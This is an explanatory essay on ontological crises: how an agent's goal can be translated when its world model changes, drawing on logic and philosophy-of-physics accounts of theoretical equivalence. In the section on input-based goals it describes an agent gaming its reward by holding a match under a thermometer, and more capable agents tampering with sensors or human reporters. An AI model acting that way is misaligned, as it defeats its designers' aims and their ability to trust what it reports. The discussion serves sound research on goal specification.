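# When two world models count as the same for the purpose of carrying over goals

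## How a change of world model can leave a goal undefined

An agent, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the world and usually states its goal in that model's terms. If the agent later adopts a better model with different terms, the old goal may no longer determine which outcomes are better than others. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, a term de Blanc introduced in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

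De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the motion of atoms, so the agent can score any situation by working out how the atoms in the region move. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and have no sharp boundaries. Its new description of the region may not refer to atoms at all. The agent no longer has a way to apply its goal, even though the wording hasn't changed.

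Physicists also define temperature for quantum systems, so this agent may still be able to carry over its goal, but it has to choose between two rules for temperature. Its old rule, taken literally, treats temperature as proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. In a crystal near absolute zero, this rule gives a reading well above zero, because quantum mechanics does not let the atoms come to rest. The thermodynamic definition, which ties temperature to how a system's entropy changes with its energy, gives a reading near zero. The two rules agree in classical physics, so the agent could not tell from what it had learned which one it was following.

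A world model is an agent's representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. The model's ontology is the kinds of things, properties and states that it contains. A utility function gives each state or history in a world model a number for how much the agent wants it. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably, but an agent can be badly wrong about the world even when its ontology has the right kinds of things in it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery point, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. The drone needs a corrected map, but "delivery point" means the same thing before and after the correction. In the temperature agent's new model, by contrast, "atom" may have no meaning at all.

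One way to avoid the difficulty is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by maximising a reward signal that is part of its input. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. The signal is only a proxy for that, and it may be easier for the agent to manipulate than the surroundings are. For example, an agent that wants a certain thermometer reading can hold a match under the thermometer.

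### Carrying the goal across

De Blanc's basic proposal is short. Write O₀ for the set of states in the old world model and O₁ for the set of states in the new one. The old utility function is U: O₀ → ℝ. Now find a map φ: O₁ → O₀, which assigns an old state to every new state, and compose the two:

(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s)) for every new state s.

The result, U∘φ, is the pulled-back goal. To score a new state, the agent uses φ to translate it into an old state, then takes that state's utility under U. Suppose the old model of a room has three states, cold, right and hot, with utilities 0, 1 and 0. The new model has six states because it also records whether the air is dry or damp. The obvious φ ignores humidity, so the pulled-back goal gives 1 to both "right and dry" and "right and damp".

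The translation runs from the better model to the worse one because the agent now plans in the new model. Each plan leads to a new state that needs a utility, and U is defined only on old states. A map from old states to new ones would not supply these utilities. It would have to send "right" to a single new state, perhaps "right and dry", which would leave "right and damp" without a utility. If it sent two old states with different utilities to the same new state, that state would have two utilities. A function from new states to old ones avoids both problems because it assigns exactly one old state to every new state.

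De Blanc also allows φ to be probabilistic, giving a probability for each old state instead of a single old state. The pulled-back utility of a new state s is then a weighted average, the sum over old states o of φ(o|s)·U(o). A new state that counts as "right" with probability 0.7 and "hot" with probability 0.3 has utility 0.7. The same method works if utility attaches to whole histories, as it does for Levine, with φ mapping each new history to an old one.

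If φ translates each new state to a single old state, the pulled-back goal cannot prefer one new state to another when both translate to the same old state. For example, an agent might want a room as warm as possible but know temperature only in whole degrees. If it acquires a finer scale, and φ translates both 20.1 and 20.9 to 20, the pulled-back goal gives it no reason to warm the room from 20.1 to 20.9.

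The larger limitation is that the formula accepts any φ. There are 3⁶ = 729 definite maps from six new states to three old ones, and together they produce 64 different well-defined goals, including one that is met whenever the room is hot or cold and never when it is right. Choosing a map that preserves what the goal was about requires a further criterion, which the sameness of the world models may provide. If the two models are the same in some precise sense, the matching that shows this is a natural candidate for φ. If they are only similar, one can look for the φ that comes closest to such a matching, as de Blanc's own procedure does.

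### What can change

How hard it is to find φ depends on what the new model does to the old one. There are four basic possibilities:

- It renames: the agent switches from Celsius to kelvin, and every old state has exactly one new counterpart.
- It splits a state: after the discovery of neutrons, what was simply carbon is either carbon-12 or carbon-14.
- It drops a kind of thing: a believer loses faith, and the God whom the believer wanted to please is gone from the picture.
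- It adds a kind of thing: a hospital cleaner who knew only about visible dirt learns about bacteria.

Renaming states is harmless, since φ undoes it. A model that splits states is called a refinement, and it also has an obvious φ, which maps the split states back to the original one. But that doesn't settle whether the agent ought to ignore the new distinction. The carbon example comes from *ontology identification*, an article on the online forum LessWrong. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so it is unclear whether an agent that values carbon also values carbon-14. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question on which people draw on many of their other values.

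The loss of faith, the human example in LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, is a harder case. God is in every state of the believer's old model and in no state of the new one, so no old state is the obvious translation of any new one. Adding a kind of thing to a model can also cause problems, though it seems milder. Formally, it often amounts to splitting an old state, as when "clean ward" becomes "clean ward with bacteria" and "clean ward without bacteria". A cleaner who translates the new states back by ignoring the bacteria will be indifferent to infection, even though preventing infection was presumably the reason for cleaning the ward.

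Real changes of model combine these kinds of change. Quantum physics, for example, drops atoms as basic objects and also adds quantum states. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the ontology identification problem covers many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods, with changes in the level of detail as one broad category. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any single recipe for φ.

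*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives some reason to expect that a change of world model will not often leave a goal undefined. It suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level models, the sort that contain tables and chairs, so people can keep their values while their physics changes radically. For example, people still wanted warm houses after quantum mechanics was developed in the 1920s. The paper leaves open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes, as it does in the believer's case.

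### Theories and structures

Before artificial agents existed, logicians and philosophers of science were already asking when two scientific theories count as the same. Their answers depend on two notions, theory and structure. A theory, in the logician's sense, is a vocabulary together with axioms stated in it. A structure is a mathematical object in which all of a theory's axioms are true. (Logicians call this a "model", but "structure" avoids confusion with world models.) For example, the theory of linear order has a vocabulary of one symbol, <, read as "comes before". Its axioms are that nothing comes before itself, that if a < b and b < c then a < c, and that of any two different things one comes before the other. The whole numbers in their usual order are a structure of this theory, and so are the headwords of a dictionary in alphabetical order.

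World models fit this description fairly well. The vocabulary corresponds to the ontology, the axioms to the rules for how the world changes after each action, and the structures to the complete histories that those rules permit. For example, a very simple heating controller might have the vocabulary "cold at time t" and "heater on at time t", and one axiom, that if the room is cold and the heater is on, the room is not cold an hour later. Each structure is then a full record of the room and the heater that obeys the axiom, and a utility function assigns each record a number. So a criterion for when two theories are the same can also serve as a criterion for when two world models are the same.

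To translate an old theory into a new one, a logician defines each old word by a formula in the new vocabulary. For example, "cold" might become "having energy below e". The same definitions map structures in the opposite direction, from new to old. Given a new structure, we can construct an old one by checking where the formula for each old word holds. This map between structures is φ, so defining the old terms in the new vocabulary and mapping new states to old ones are two descriptions of the same operation.

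Most world models assign probabilities and include the agent's own actions, while theories in logic textbooks do neither. A trained neural network also has no list of axioms to inspect. Because of these differences, some of the criteria below come from computer science.

### Whether the crisis ever happens

Arguably, a properly designed agent never has this problem. Suppose its designers write its utility function, U, and its prior (the probabilities it initially assigns to every hypothesis about the world) in the same ontology. The agent then learns by moving probability from some hypotheses to others. All of the hypotheses use the original terms, so U applies to all of them. Strange evidence may confuse the agent or lead it to some elaborate hypothesis, but the agent keeps its ontology and U always has a value. On this view, de Blanc's crisis arises only because de Blanc lets the agent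 replace one ontology with another.

The argument is correct about agents of that design, but keeping a goal defined is not much of an improvement if the goal no longer applies to the actual world. *ontology identification* describes a diamond-making agent with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. Quantum experiments fit no straightforward universe of that kind. The simplest hypothesis still available is that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the agent's camera. The agent then pursues its goal in the universe that contains the computer. A temperature agent of this design would try to warm a region of that outer universe, and would care about the actual room only as far as the room helped with that. The article adds that an agent that gives probability zero to every universe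 made of quarks behaves exactly like one that gives all such universes the same utility.

Agents that learn their world models also change the terms those models use, even without a discovery in physics. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do, what objects the game contains or what counts as winning. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes programs that pick out objects and their types from the pixels, predict the next state and predict the reward. When a prediction fails, Claude rewrites the programs.

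The system also counts what happens to each type of object after each action in each context. It assumes that the games are deterministic, so if pushing a block sometimes moves it and sometimes doesn't, the world model is probably treating two situations as one. The system passes the worst such cases to the language model, which looks for a distinction that would separate the outcomes. If it finds one, the system uses it to split the state. The agent cleared 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% for efficiency relative to human players, compared with 1.5% for the language model alone. Removing the counts, which guide exploration as well as state splitting, lowered the score by 20 points.

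The set of all programs the agent might write could serve as a fixed ontology, but a utility function over that set would avoid translation only if it could find the temperature of the room inside any program that predicts well. *Ontology identification* argues that no general rule exists for reading such facts off an arbitrary program. Courtis and colleagues do not offer a way to carry a goal over either. Their agent revises its idea of the goal along with everything else, which works because the game keeps sending rewards that correct it. An agent that received its goal once, in the old terms, gets no such correction and must rely on φ.

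### Six views of sameness

What φ has to preserve depends on what makes two world models the same, and there are six main views. On the most permissive view, two models are the same if they make the same predictions about everything observable. Many logicians require that each model's vocabulary be definable in the other's, so that whatever can be expressed in one translates into the other and back without loss. A third view compares the structures of the two models, together with the symmetries and other maps between them, regardless of vocabulary. A fourth also requires the two models to be about the same things in the world. Computer scientists often match states, and count two models as the same if matched states give the same observations and lead to matched states after every action. The sixth view requires only that the quantities mentioned in the goal have counterparts in both models.

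## First view: the same if they make the same predictions

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they apply to the same situations and make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe. Almost everyone agrees that two theories must be empirically equivalent to count as the same. Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity, for example, predict slightly different orbits for Mercury, and astronomers can measure the difference, so nobody counts them as one theory. The first view holds that empirical equivalence is also enough to make two theories the same.

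Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, traces this view mainly to philosophers of the first two thirds of the twentieth century. Operationalists, following the physicist Percy Bridgman, took a theory to be a tool for making predictions, so for them two theories with the same predictions had the same content. Positivists held that a statement has meaning only if someone could verify it by measurement or mathematical proof. On this view, two theories that agree on all their testable claims agree on all their meaningful ones.

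Hans Reichenbach used geometry as his example. Suppose surveyors lay measuring rods across a surface and conclude from the counts that it is curved. Someone else could maintain that the surface is flat and that an undetectable force stretches or shrinks each rod by exactly the amount needed to produce the same counts. No measurement could settle the matter, so Reichenbach concluded that the choice between the two geometries is a convention. Now suppose an agent's goal is to build two fences of equal length. If each fence measures 100 rods, the agent has succeeded according to the first account but may have failed according to the second, because the force may shrink the rods more at one fence than at the other. A positivist would say that the two accounts don't really disagree, and that the goal can only be about the rod count.

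### Norton's argument

Few philosophers still hold the positivist theory of meaning, so the best current case for the view comes from Norton (2003, in print 2008). *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* argues against the claim that evidence always fits more than one rival theory. Defenders of that claim cite pairs of theories with identical predictions, but Norton replies that these pairs are probably not rivals.

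Proving that two theories agree on every observation requires a manageable description of everything each theory predicts. In practice, that description has to use the theory's own central terms, because if a short description could do without them, scientists could drop them. So a proof short enough for a journal article has to connect the central terms of one theory with those of the other. If everything in each theory has a counterpart in the other, they look like two wordings of one theory. If one theory has something extra, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the extra part is a strong candidate for representing nothing physical. Worrall makes the related point that theories that share all their observational consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims.

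Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electromagnetism is the standard example. Lorentz believed that a medium called the ether fills space, and that anything at rest in the ether is truly at rest. In his theory, moving clocks slow down and moving rods shrink so that no experiment can reveal what is truly at rest. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without the ether, and most physicists decided that there had never been a true state of rest.

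Norton does not apply this reasoning to every pair. The theory that God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils, matches ordinary geology on every observation. But to work out which fossils there should be, its supporters must first assume the ancient past and then deny it. Norton thinks the fossils are good evidence for the ancient past and no evidence for creation in 4004 BC. The same goes for the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago with everyone's memories in place. Someone who wants to have kept a promise made last year may have succeeded on the ordinary account, but on the five-minute account there was no promise to keep. Norton's argument therefore supports the first view for pairs like Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, but does not support it for goals about the past.

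Even for the first kind of pair, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, object that discarding the extra part is a separate decision that needs its own evidence. For example, standard particle physics makes the same predictions as standard particle physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage. If someone builds a dragon detector a century from now, the two theories will turn out to have been different all along, even though ignoring the dragon seems safe now. Frost-Arnold and Magnus don't think any rule settles when to discard the extra part. They suggest keeping it if future instruments may well detect it, as physicists expected of neutrinos, or if it helps scientists develop the theory. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, challenges the standard case itself by disputing Norton's treatment of the ether's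 state of rest as surplus.

An agent may also hesitate because its goal mentions the extra part, since a utility function can depend entirely on something that doesn't affect any prediction. For example, if an agent wants to be at rest in the ether and then adopts special relativity, its new model contains nothing for that goal to refer to. A defender of the first view can answer that nobody could ever have checked whether the agent was at rest in the ether, so it has lost nothing that anyone could notice. That answer seems right for the ether.

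### Which observations count

To compare the predictions of two theories, we have to describe the experiment in terms that belong to neither, which can be hard. Weatherall asks what Newtonian gravity predicts near a black hole, or what classical physics predicts for a measurement of an electron's spin. Classical theories may have no way to represent these situations. Theories also affect what counts as a measurement. Drezet (2024), in *Arrival time and Bohmian Mechanics*, recalls Einstein's 1926 remark to Werner Heisenberg that only the theory determines what is measurable.

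One way round this is to give up on "everything observable" and list the observations that matter. Kuntz and Liberati (2026), in *Off-shell equivalence in quantum field theory and gravity*, do so for physics. They define equivalence relative to a class of probes, where a probe D is a full specification of a measurement, such as a detector's path and the times at which someone switches it on. Two models are equivalent relative to the class if there is a smooth, invertible map φ from the states of the second to those of the first such that

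O₂(D, s) = O₁(D, φ(s)) for every probe D in the class and every state s,

where O₁ and O₂ are the results that the two models give. The map may exist for only part of the range of states, in which case the equivalence holds only there.

Whether two models count as the same can depend on the probes used to compare them. Particle physicists fire particles at each other and record what comes out, and certain changes of variables in their equations leave all of the predicted results unchanged. In the usual formalism, the same changes can alter the calculated response of a field to a disturbance, which cosmologists often need. So two descriptions can be equivalent for collider experiments but not for cosmology. The probe must also be the same in both descriptions. Kuntz and Liberati discuss two descriptions of gravity that use different measures of distance and time. If a physicist uses the same-looking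 formula for a clock's reading in both, the answers disagree, because the formula refers to a different clock in the second description. The readings match once the physicist translates the clock properly.

For quantum theories, Kuntz and Liberati also require agreement only up to a stated accuracy, and ignore terms beyond a chosen order of approximation. An agent could similarly treat two models as the same if their predictions differ by less than, for example, 0.1 degrees. But such differences can add up. If fifty revisions each moved the model's predictions by 0.09 degrees in the same direction, the agent would count every revision as no change, even though the final predictions would differ from the original ones by 4.5 degrees.

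### Goals about inputs

If the probes are just the agent's own sensors, one kind of goal fits the first view exactly. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and inputs, and u(h) its utility. A world model M gives each history a probability P_M(h|π) if the agent follows plan π. The plan's expected utility is

V_M(π) = Σ_h P_M(h|π)·u(h).

If two models give every history the same probability under every plan, then each plan has the same value in both, for any goal about inputs. If the models disagree about the probability of even one history under some plan, a goal that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to all others gives that plan different values in the two models. Empirical equivalence relative to the agent's sensors is therefore exactly the condition for preserving every goal about inputs.

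AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has a goal of this kind. Its world model is a mixture of all the programs that could have produced its inputs so far, with more weight on shorter programs. These programs may describe very different worlds, but AIXI doesn't have to find a room or an atom in any of them because it needs only the reward signal, which every program produces. A corrected model will usually make different predictions, and AIXI will then choose different plans, but u still applies to every history. The exception is a change to the agent's body. De Blanc lists replacing sensors or motors as an open problem.

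The drawback is that u assigns the same value to any two outcomes that produce the same history. This is the general form of de Blanc's objection to such goals. The agent with a match under its thermometer may correctly represent the room as cold and the match as burning, but its plan still scores well because u depends only on the reading.

A warm room and a cold room with a match under the thermometer are observably different, because anyone who walks into the cold one will feel the cold. They are the same only relative to that one thermometer, so positivism does not justify the agent in treating them as the same. The arguments of Reichenbach and Norton concern differences that nobody could ever detect, but most of what designers want from an agent is easy to detect for someone in the right place.

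The best defence of input-based goals starts from that fact. Designers can add inputs, such as more thermometers, a camera, or a person who reports whether the room is comfortable. The history also contains the agent's own actions, so u can penalise suspicious ones. The alternative, a goal about the world, depends on φ, and an error in φ could redirect the goal without anyone noticing, whereas people can inspect a reward signal and correct it.

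This is a good defence wherever interfering with the inputs is harder than doing the task, as it is in most simple video games. It gets weaker as the agent gets more capable, since the agent can interfere with each new sensor too, including the person who reports. Penalising suspicious actions also brings back the old difficulty, because it requires rules about objects in the world. To penalise holding a match under the thermometer, for example, the designers need a rule that recognises matches and thermometers in raw camera images.

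### Particles with and without positions

In standard quantum mechanics, a wave function ψ describes the state of a particle. The quantity |ψ(x)|² gives the probability density for finding the particle at x if someone measures its position. Before the measurement the particle usually has no definite position. Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered in 1952, keeps ψ and its usual equation but adds an actual position Q at every moment. The particle moves with velocity

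dQ/dt = (ħ/m)·Im(∇ψ/ψ), evaluated at Q,

where m is the particle's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the positions in a large collection of particles start out distributed as |ψ|², this equation keeps them so. The results of other measurements also end up as positions, for instance of a pointer or of ink on paper, and physicists therefore widely regard the two theories as empirically equivalent.

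Suppose an agent gets one point whenever a particle passes through the upper of two slits. In the Bohmian account, which Drezet works through for a symmetrical experiment of this kind, the paths can't cross the plane midway between the slits, so a particle that lands on the upper half of the screen must have come through the upper slit. Every run has a definite score. In standard quantum mechanics, the wave function passes through both slits, and there is no fact about which one the particle took. The first view counts the two theories as the same, although the goal is well defined only in the Bohmian one.

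Some goals about position do carry over. Suppose an agent wants the particle to be in the left half of a box at noon, and switches from the Bohmian model to the standard one. It can use a probabilistic φ that maps each ψ to a position x with probability density |ψ(x)|². The pulled-back utility of ψ is then the integral of |ψ|² over the left half. A Bohmian agent that knows only ψ about the particle computes the same number as its expected utility, so the two agents will rank their plans the same way.

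Goals about motion are harder to carry over, because |ψ|² does not determine how the particles move. Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025), in *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, point out that unlimited alternatives to the velocity equation give the same density but different paths. They construct one for particles that enter a barrier too high for them to cross in classical physics. Under the standard equation, the particles inside the barrier are at rest. Under the alternative, they move in both directions at a finite speed, and the two flows cancel. An agent that wants the particles to be at rest has therefore succeeded under the standard equation but failed under the alternative. Because both versions make the same predictions about where the particles are, the agent cannot use those predictions to decide which version to translate its goal into.

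Klaers and colleagues think they have measured the speed. In their experiment, photons travel along a channel beside a second channel and gradually leak across. Slower photons have more time to leak, so over a short distance x the fraction in the second channel is about (Jx/v)², where J is the strength of the coupling and v is the speed. Inside the barrier, where the Bohmian velocity is close to zero, this method gave speeds of several thousand kilometres per second. Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, reply that Bohmian mechanics predicts the same distributions as the standard theory, and hence the same "speeds" when they are calculated this way. *Apparent energy-speed relationship poses no challenge to Bohmian mechanics* (2025) concludes that the method does not measure speed. Both sides accept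 that Bohmian mechanics reproduces the measured distribution of photons. They disagree about whether that distribution reveals a speed, and it is hard to see how any description neutral between the theories could settle that.

The equivalence of pilot-wave theory and quantum mechanics also depends on conditions. Manero, Muciño and Okon (2025), in *A disputable assumption behind the empirical equivalence*, show that the usual proof assumes that every measurement record is stored in positions. If a pointer's velocity could also store a record, an observer could learn more about a particle's position than |ψ|² allows, including which path it took. Valentini (2024), in *The trouble with pilot-wave theory*, treats the |ψ|² distribution as a special equilibrium and holds that the two theories' predictions differ outside it. Norton also notes that the predictions do not match exactly. Bohm compared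 the chance of one visible discrepancy to that of a kettle freezing on a fire.

None of this gives much reason to expect a discrepancy in an ordinary laboratory. But the agreement in predictions is little help to the agent that is counting particles at the upper slit. Norton takes no side, but observes that a traditional physicist can dismiss Q as superfluous. Doing so would also dismiss what this agent cares about. The agent also cannot recover Q from the standard description, because the same ψ is compatible with many positions.

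## Second view: the same if each can be translated into the other

Isaac Newton published the *Principia* in Latin in 1687. Andrew Motte translated it into English in 1729 and Émilie du Châtelet into French in 1749, and both translations express the same theory of gravity as the original. The second view applies this reasoning to theories with different technical vocabularies. It counts two theories as the same if we can translate every claim in each into a claim in the other that is true under exactly the same conditions.

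The philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. O. Quine proposed versions of this criterion in the 1970s. As Weatherall recounts, both wanted to allow for theories that make all the same predictions but different claims about the world. Glymour was defending scientific realism, the position that theories describe more than anyone can observe. If two theories make the same predictions but cannot be translated into each other, a realist can conclude that at most one of them is true. Quine wanted to know when two theories with the same predictions are rivals and when they are one theory worded differently.

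This criterion suits the agent that gets a point whenever a particle passes through the upper slit. The Bohmian claim "the particle went through the upper slit" has no translation into standard quantum mechanics, so the two theories are different by this criterion. The agent therefore has good reason to treat the switch between them as a threat to its goal.

To apply the criterion to goals, suppose an agent's goal is a sentence, and its utility function gives 1 to every history in which the sentence is true and 0 to every other history. A graded goal can be a list of sentences, each worth some number of points. When the agent changes its world model, it translates each sentence and keeps the number of points the same, so whether the goal carries over depends on what counts as a translation.

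### Definitions in both directions

Logicians construct translations out of definitions. Take a theory T and a new word p that is not in its vocabulary. An explicit definition of p is a sentence of the form

for all x, p(x) if and only if D(x),

where D(x) is a formula that uses only the vocabulary of T. Words that relate several things, such as "between", work the same way with more variables. Names and function words must meet an extra condition, which is that the axioms of T imply that exactly one thing fits the definition. For example, we can define a name for the tallest mountain only if the theory implies that one mountain is taller than all the others.

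A definitional extension of a theory adds new words to it, with one explicit definition for each. Two theories with no vocabulary in common are definitionally equivalent if each can be extended with definitions of all the other's words so that the two extended theories have exactly the same consequences.

*Morita Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson 2015) gives three reasons to think that a definitional extension adds nothing to a theory. Every structure of the old theory becomes a structure of the extended one in exactly one way, because the definitions determine where each new word applies. The extension has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. And every sentence with new words is equivalent to one in the old vocabulary.

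One of their examples is the theory of linear order, which mathematicians write sometimes with < and sometimes with ≤. The same definitions work for ranks in an organisation, where some pairs of people may have no ranking between them. Suppose an agent's old model has one word, >, with x > y meaning that x stands strictly above y. Its axioms are that nobody stands strictly above themselves, and that if x > y and y > z then x > z. The new model has the word ≥ instead, with x ≥ y meaning that x stands above y or is the same person as y. Its axioms are that x ≥ x, that if x ≥ y and y ≥ z then x ≥ z, and that if x ≥ y and y ≥ x then x = y. The two definitions are:

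- x ≥ y if and only if x > y or x = y
- x > y if and only if x ≥ y and x ≠ y

The agent is an egalitarian whose goal is that nobody stands strictly above anybody else:

for all x and y, not (x > y).

To translate the goal into the new vocabulary, the agent replaces x > y with its definition:

for all x and y, not (x ≥ y and x ≠ y).

To translate it back, the agent replaces x ≥ y in the same way:

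for all x and y, not ((x > y or x = y) and x ≠ y).

This is longer than the original but true in the same cases. The option x = y conflicts with x ≠ y, so it drops out. The condition x ≠ y is then redundant, because nobody stands strictly above themselves. This leaves "not (x > y)".

The definitions also supply φ. A state of the new model is a chart of who stands at or above whom. If the agent deletes every entry that pairs a person with themselves, it gets a chart of who stands strictly above whom, which is a state of the old model. Barrett and Halvorson prove in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* that, in general, a translated sentence is true in a new structure exactly when the original sentence is true in the old structure constructed from the new one. So the agent can translate its goal or pull it back along φ, and every new state gets the same score either way.

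A refinement usually fails this test. Suppose the new model allows ties, so that two different people can each stand at or above the other. The agent can still define the old relation > using the new relation ≥, since x > y if and only if x ≥ y and not y ≥ x. But it can't define ≥ using >. For two people, Ann and Bo, the old model allows three charts: Ann above Bo, Bo above Ann, and neither. The new model allows four, because "neither" now splits into a tie and no ranking at all. Definitionally equivalent theories allow equally many structures for the same people, because each structure of one theory determines exactly one structure of the other. These two theories are therefore not definitionally equivalent. The egalitarian's goal still carries over to the new model, though the difference between a tie and no ranking doesn't matter to that goal.

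### Why the translation has to come back

Quine's own criterion was weaker. It required that two theories make the same predictions, and that replacing each predicate of one with some formula of the other could make the first logically equivalent to the second. Barrett and Halvorson show that this counts too many theories as equivalent. In one of their examples, put here in everyday words, both theories use the predicates "works" and "is on". According to the first, there is exactly one lamp and it works. According to the second, the lamp is also on. Replacing "works" with "works and is on" turns the first theory into the second, even though the first leaves open whether the lamp is on. Quine's requirement about predictions would exclude this pair if anyone can see the lamp, but not a similar pair about properties that nobody can observe.

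The repaired criterion requires translations in both directions. Each translation must turn the axioms of one theory into consequences of the other, and translating any formula into the other theory and back must produce a formula equivalent to the original. Barrett and Halvorson prove that for theories with no shared vocabulary, this criterion is the same as Glymour's, definitional equivalence.

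Translation can reverse a goal even when two theories translate into each other without loss. Suppose one theory says there is exactly one room and it is warm, and another says there is exactly one room and it is not warm. Reading "warm" as "not warm" translates each theory into the other and back without loss, although they contradict each other. The two theories are not definitionally equivalent, because definitional equivalence requires a shared word like "warm" to be translated as itself. But Dewar points out in *Structure and Equivalence* that both are definitionally equivalent to a third theory, in which there is exactly one thing and it is Q. An agent that wants the room warm could translate "warm" as Q, and later translate Q as "not warm". Each step translates between definitionally equivalent theories, but the agent ends up wanting a cold room. Definitional equivalence guarantees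 a translation that preserves the logical relations between sentences, but the translated words may be about different things.

### New kinds of objects

An explicit definition gives a new way to describe a theory's existing objects, but it doesn't add new ones. Definitional equivalence is therefore too strict for some familiar cases. Mathematicians can formulate Euclidean geometry with points as the only objects, with lines as the only objects, or with both. They normally regard all three as the same geometry, but the version with both kinds of object cannot be definitionally equivalent to either of the others.

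Barrett and Halvorson therefore study a looser criterion, Morita equivalence, which also allows definitions of new kinds of objects. (The name comes from Kiiti Morita's work in algebra.) There are four ways to construct a new kind of object. For a town register that lists people and houses, they would work as follows:

- *Products.* The new objects are ordered pairs, for example all the pairs of a person and a house. For each person and each house, there is exactly one pair with that person first and that house second.
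- *Disjoint unions.* The new kind pools two old kinds, as "entries in the register" pools people and houses. Every entry comes from exactly one person or exactly one house, and no entry comes from both.
- *Subsets.* The new objects are the old objects that satisfy some formula, for example the people under eighteen. The theory has to imply that there is at least one.
- *Quotients.* The new objects are classes of old ones that count as equivalent, as households are classes of people who live together. The theory has to imply that the relation behaves like an equivalence: everyone lives with themselves, living together is mutual, and if Ann lives with Bo and Bo lives with Cy, then Ann lives with Cy.

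These constructions can build on one another. For instance, we can form pairs of people and houses, then define tenancies as a subset of those pairs. Two theories are Morita equivalent if we can extend each one, in finitely many such steps, so that the resulting theories have the same vocabulary and the same consequences.

Barrett and Halvorson illustrate this with two theories, one with a single kind of object that two predicates divide, and one with two kinds of object from the start. Suppose an animal shelter replaces a model of the first type with one of the second. Its old model has animals, each of which is either a cat or a dog but not both. Its new model has cats and dogs as separate kinds and no general category of animal. The translation defines the new cats and dogs as subsets of the old animals, and the old animals as the disjoint union of the new cats and dogs. The goal "every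 animal has eaten" becomes "every cat has eaten and every dog has eaten". Translated back, it becomes "every animal that is a cat has eaten and every animal that is a dog has eaten", which is equivalent to the original goal because every animal in the old model is a cat or a dog.

Goals about a particular object are harder to translate. In the town register, "household h is in debt" has no translation into talk of individual people until we specify whose household h is. Barrett and Halvorson prove that every complete sentence about the new objects has an equivalent about the old ones, so an agent can translate "no household is in debt" directly. An agent that wants to keep one particular household out of debt also has to work out which people that household corresponds to.

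The four constructions also cannot produce, in finitely many steps, a single kind of object that covers collections of every finite size. Products give collections of a fixed size, such as pairs or triples, and repeating the step gives larger fixed sizes. This matters for an agent whose goal is about tables but whose new model contains only atoms, because tables vary in their number of atoms. The agent's new theory must already contain something that can represent such collections, such as sets or regions of space.

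### Mutual interpretability and bi-interpretability

Logicians also use criteria that allow a less exact round trip. Li (2025), in *Theoretical Equivalence as Representational Equivalence*, sets out a series of them, all based on interpretation. A theory T interprets a theory S if we can add definitions to T so that the axioms of S follow. Versions of each criterion differ in the kinds of definition they allow, for instance in whether definitions can construct new objects.

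Two theories are mutually interpretable if each interprets the other. The two translations don't have to fit together, so a goal can lose much of its meaning when it is translated into the other theory and back. For example, an agent wants a lamp to be on, and its theory is that the lamp works and may or may not be on. A second theory is that the lamp works and is on. The second theory interprets the first if each word keeps its meaning. The first interprets the second if "works" and "is on" are both translated as "works", since both of the second theory's axioms then follow from the fact that the lamp works. Translating the goal "the lamp is on" into the second theory and back therefore turns it into "the lamp works". The agent has already achieved that goal and can leave the lamp off.

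Bi-interpretability also requires that if we start with a structure of one theory, construct a structure of the other inside it, and then construct a structure of the first theory inside that, the last structure is a copy of the original. A formula in the first theory's language must match each original object with its counterpart in the copy, and the theory's axioms must imply that this matching preserves every relation. The same must hold when we start from the other theory.

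For example, we can construct the integers from the natural numbers by treating a pair (a, b) as the difference a − b, and putting pairs with the same difference into one class. We can then find the natural numbers among the integers, because they are exactly the integers that are sums of four squares. This round trip turns the number 3 into the class that contains (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2) and so on. The class plays the same role in arithmetic as the original number, though it is a different object, and a formula matches each n with the class of (n, 0). Definitional equivalence is stricter, because the round trip must return the original structure itself.

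If a goal is a complete sentence, it would be enough for a matching to exist, since the same sentences are true in a structure and its copy. The formula matters when the goal is about a particular object. An agent that wants to fill warehouse 3 needs to know which object in the copy is warehouse 3, and the formula identifies it.

### Theories that are not in first-order logic

All these definitions assume that both theories are in first-order logic, where sentences are finite and "for all" and "there is" range over the theory's objects. Physical theories rarely take this form. *Found in Translation* (Meadows 2025) gives two reasons. Physics uses the real numbers, and any first-order theory of them is also true of unintended structures, some with extra, infinitely small numbers. Physics also uses topology, which specifies the points that lie near one another by classifying certain sets of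 points as "open". One of its axioms is that the union of any number of open sets, even infinitely many, is open, but a function in first-order logic takes only finitely many inputs.

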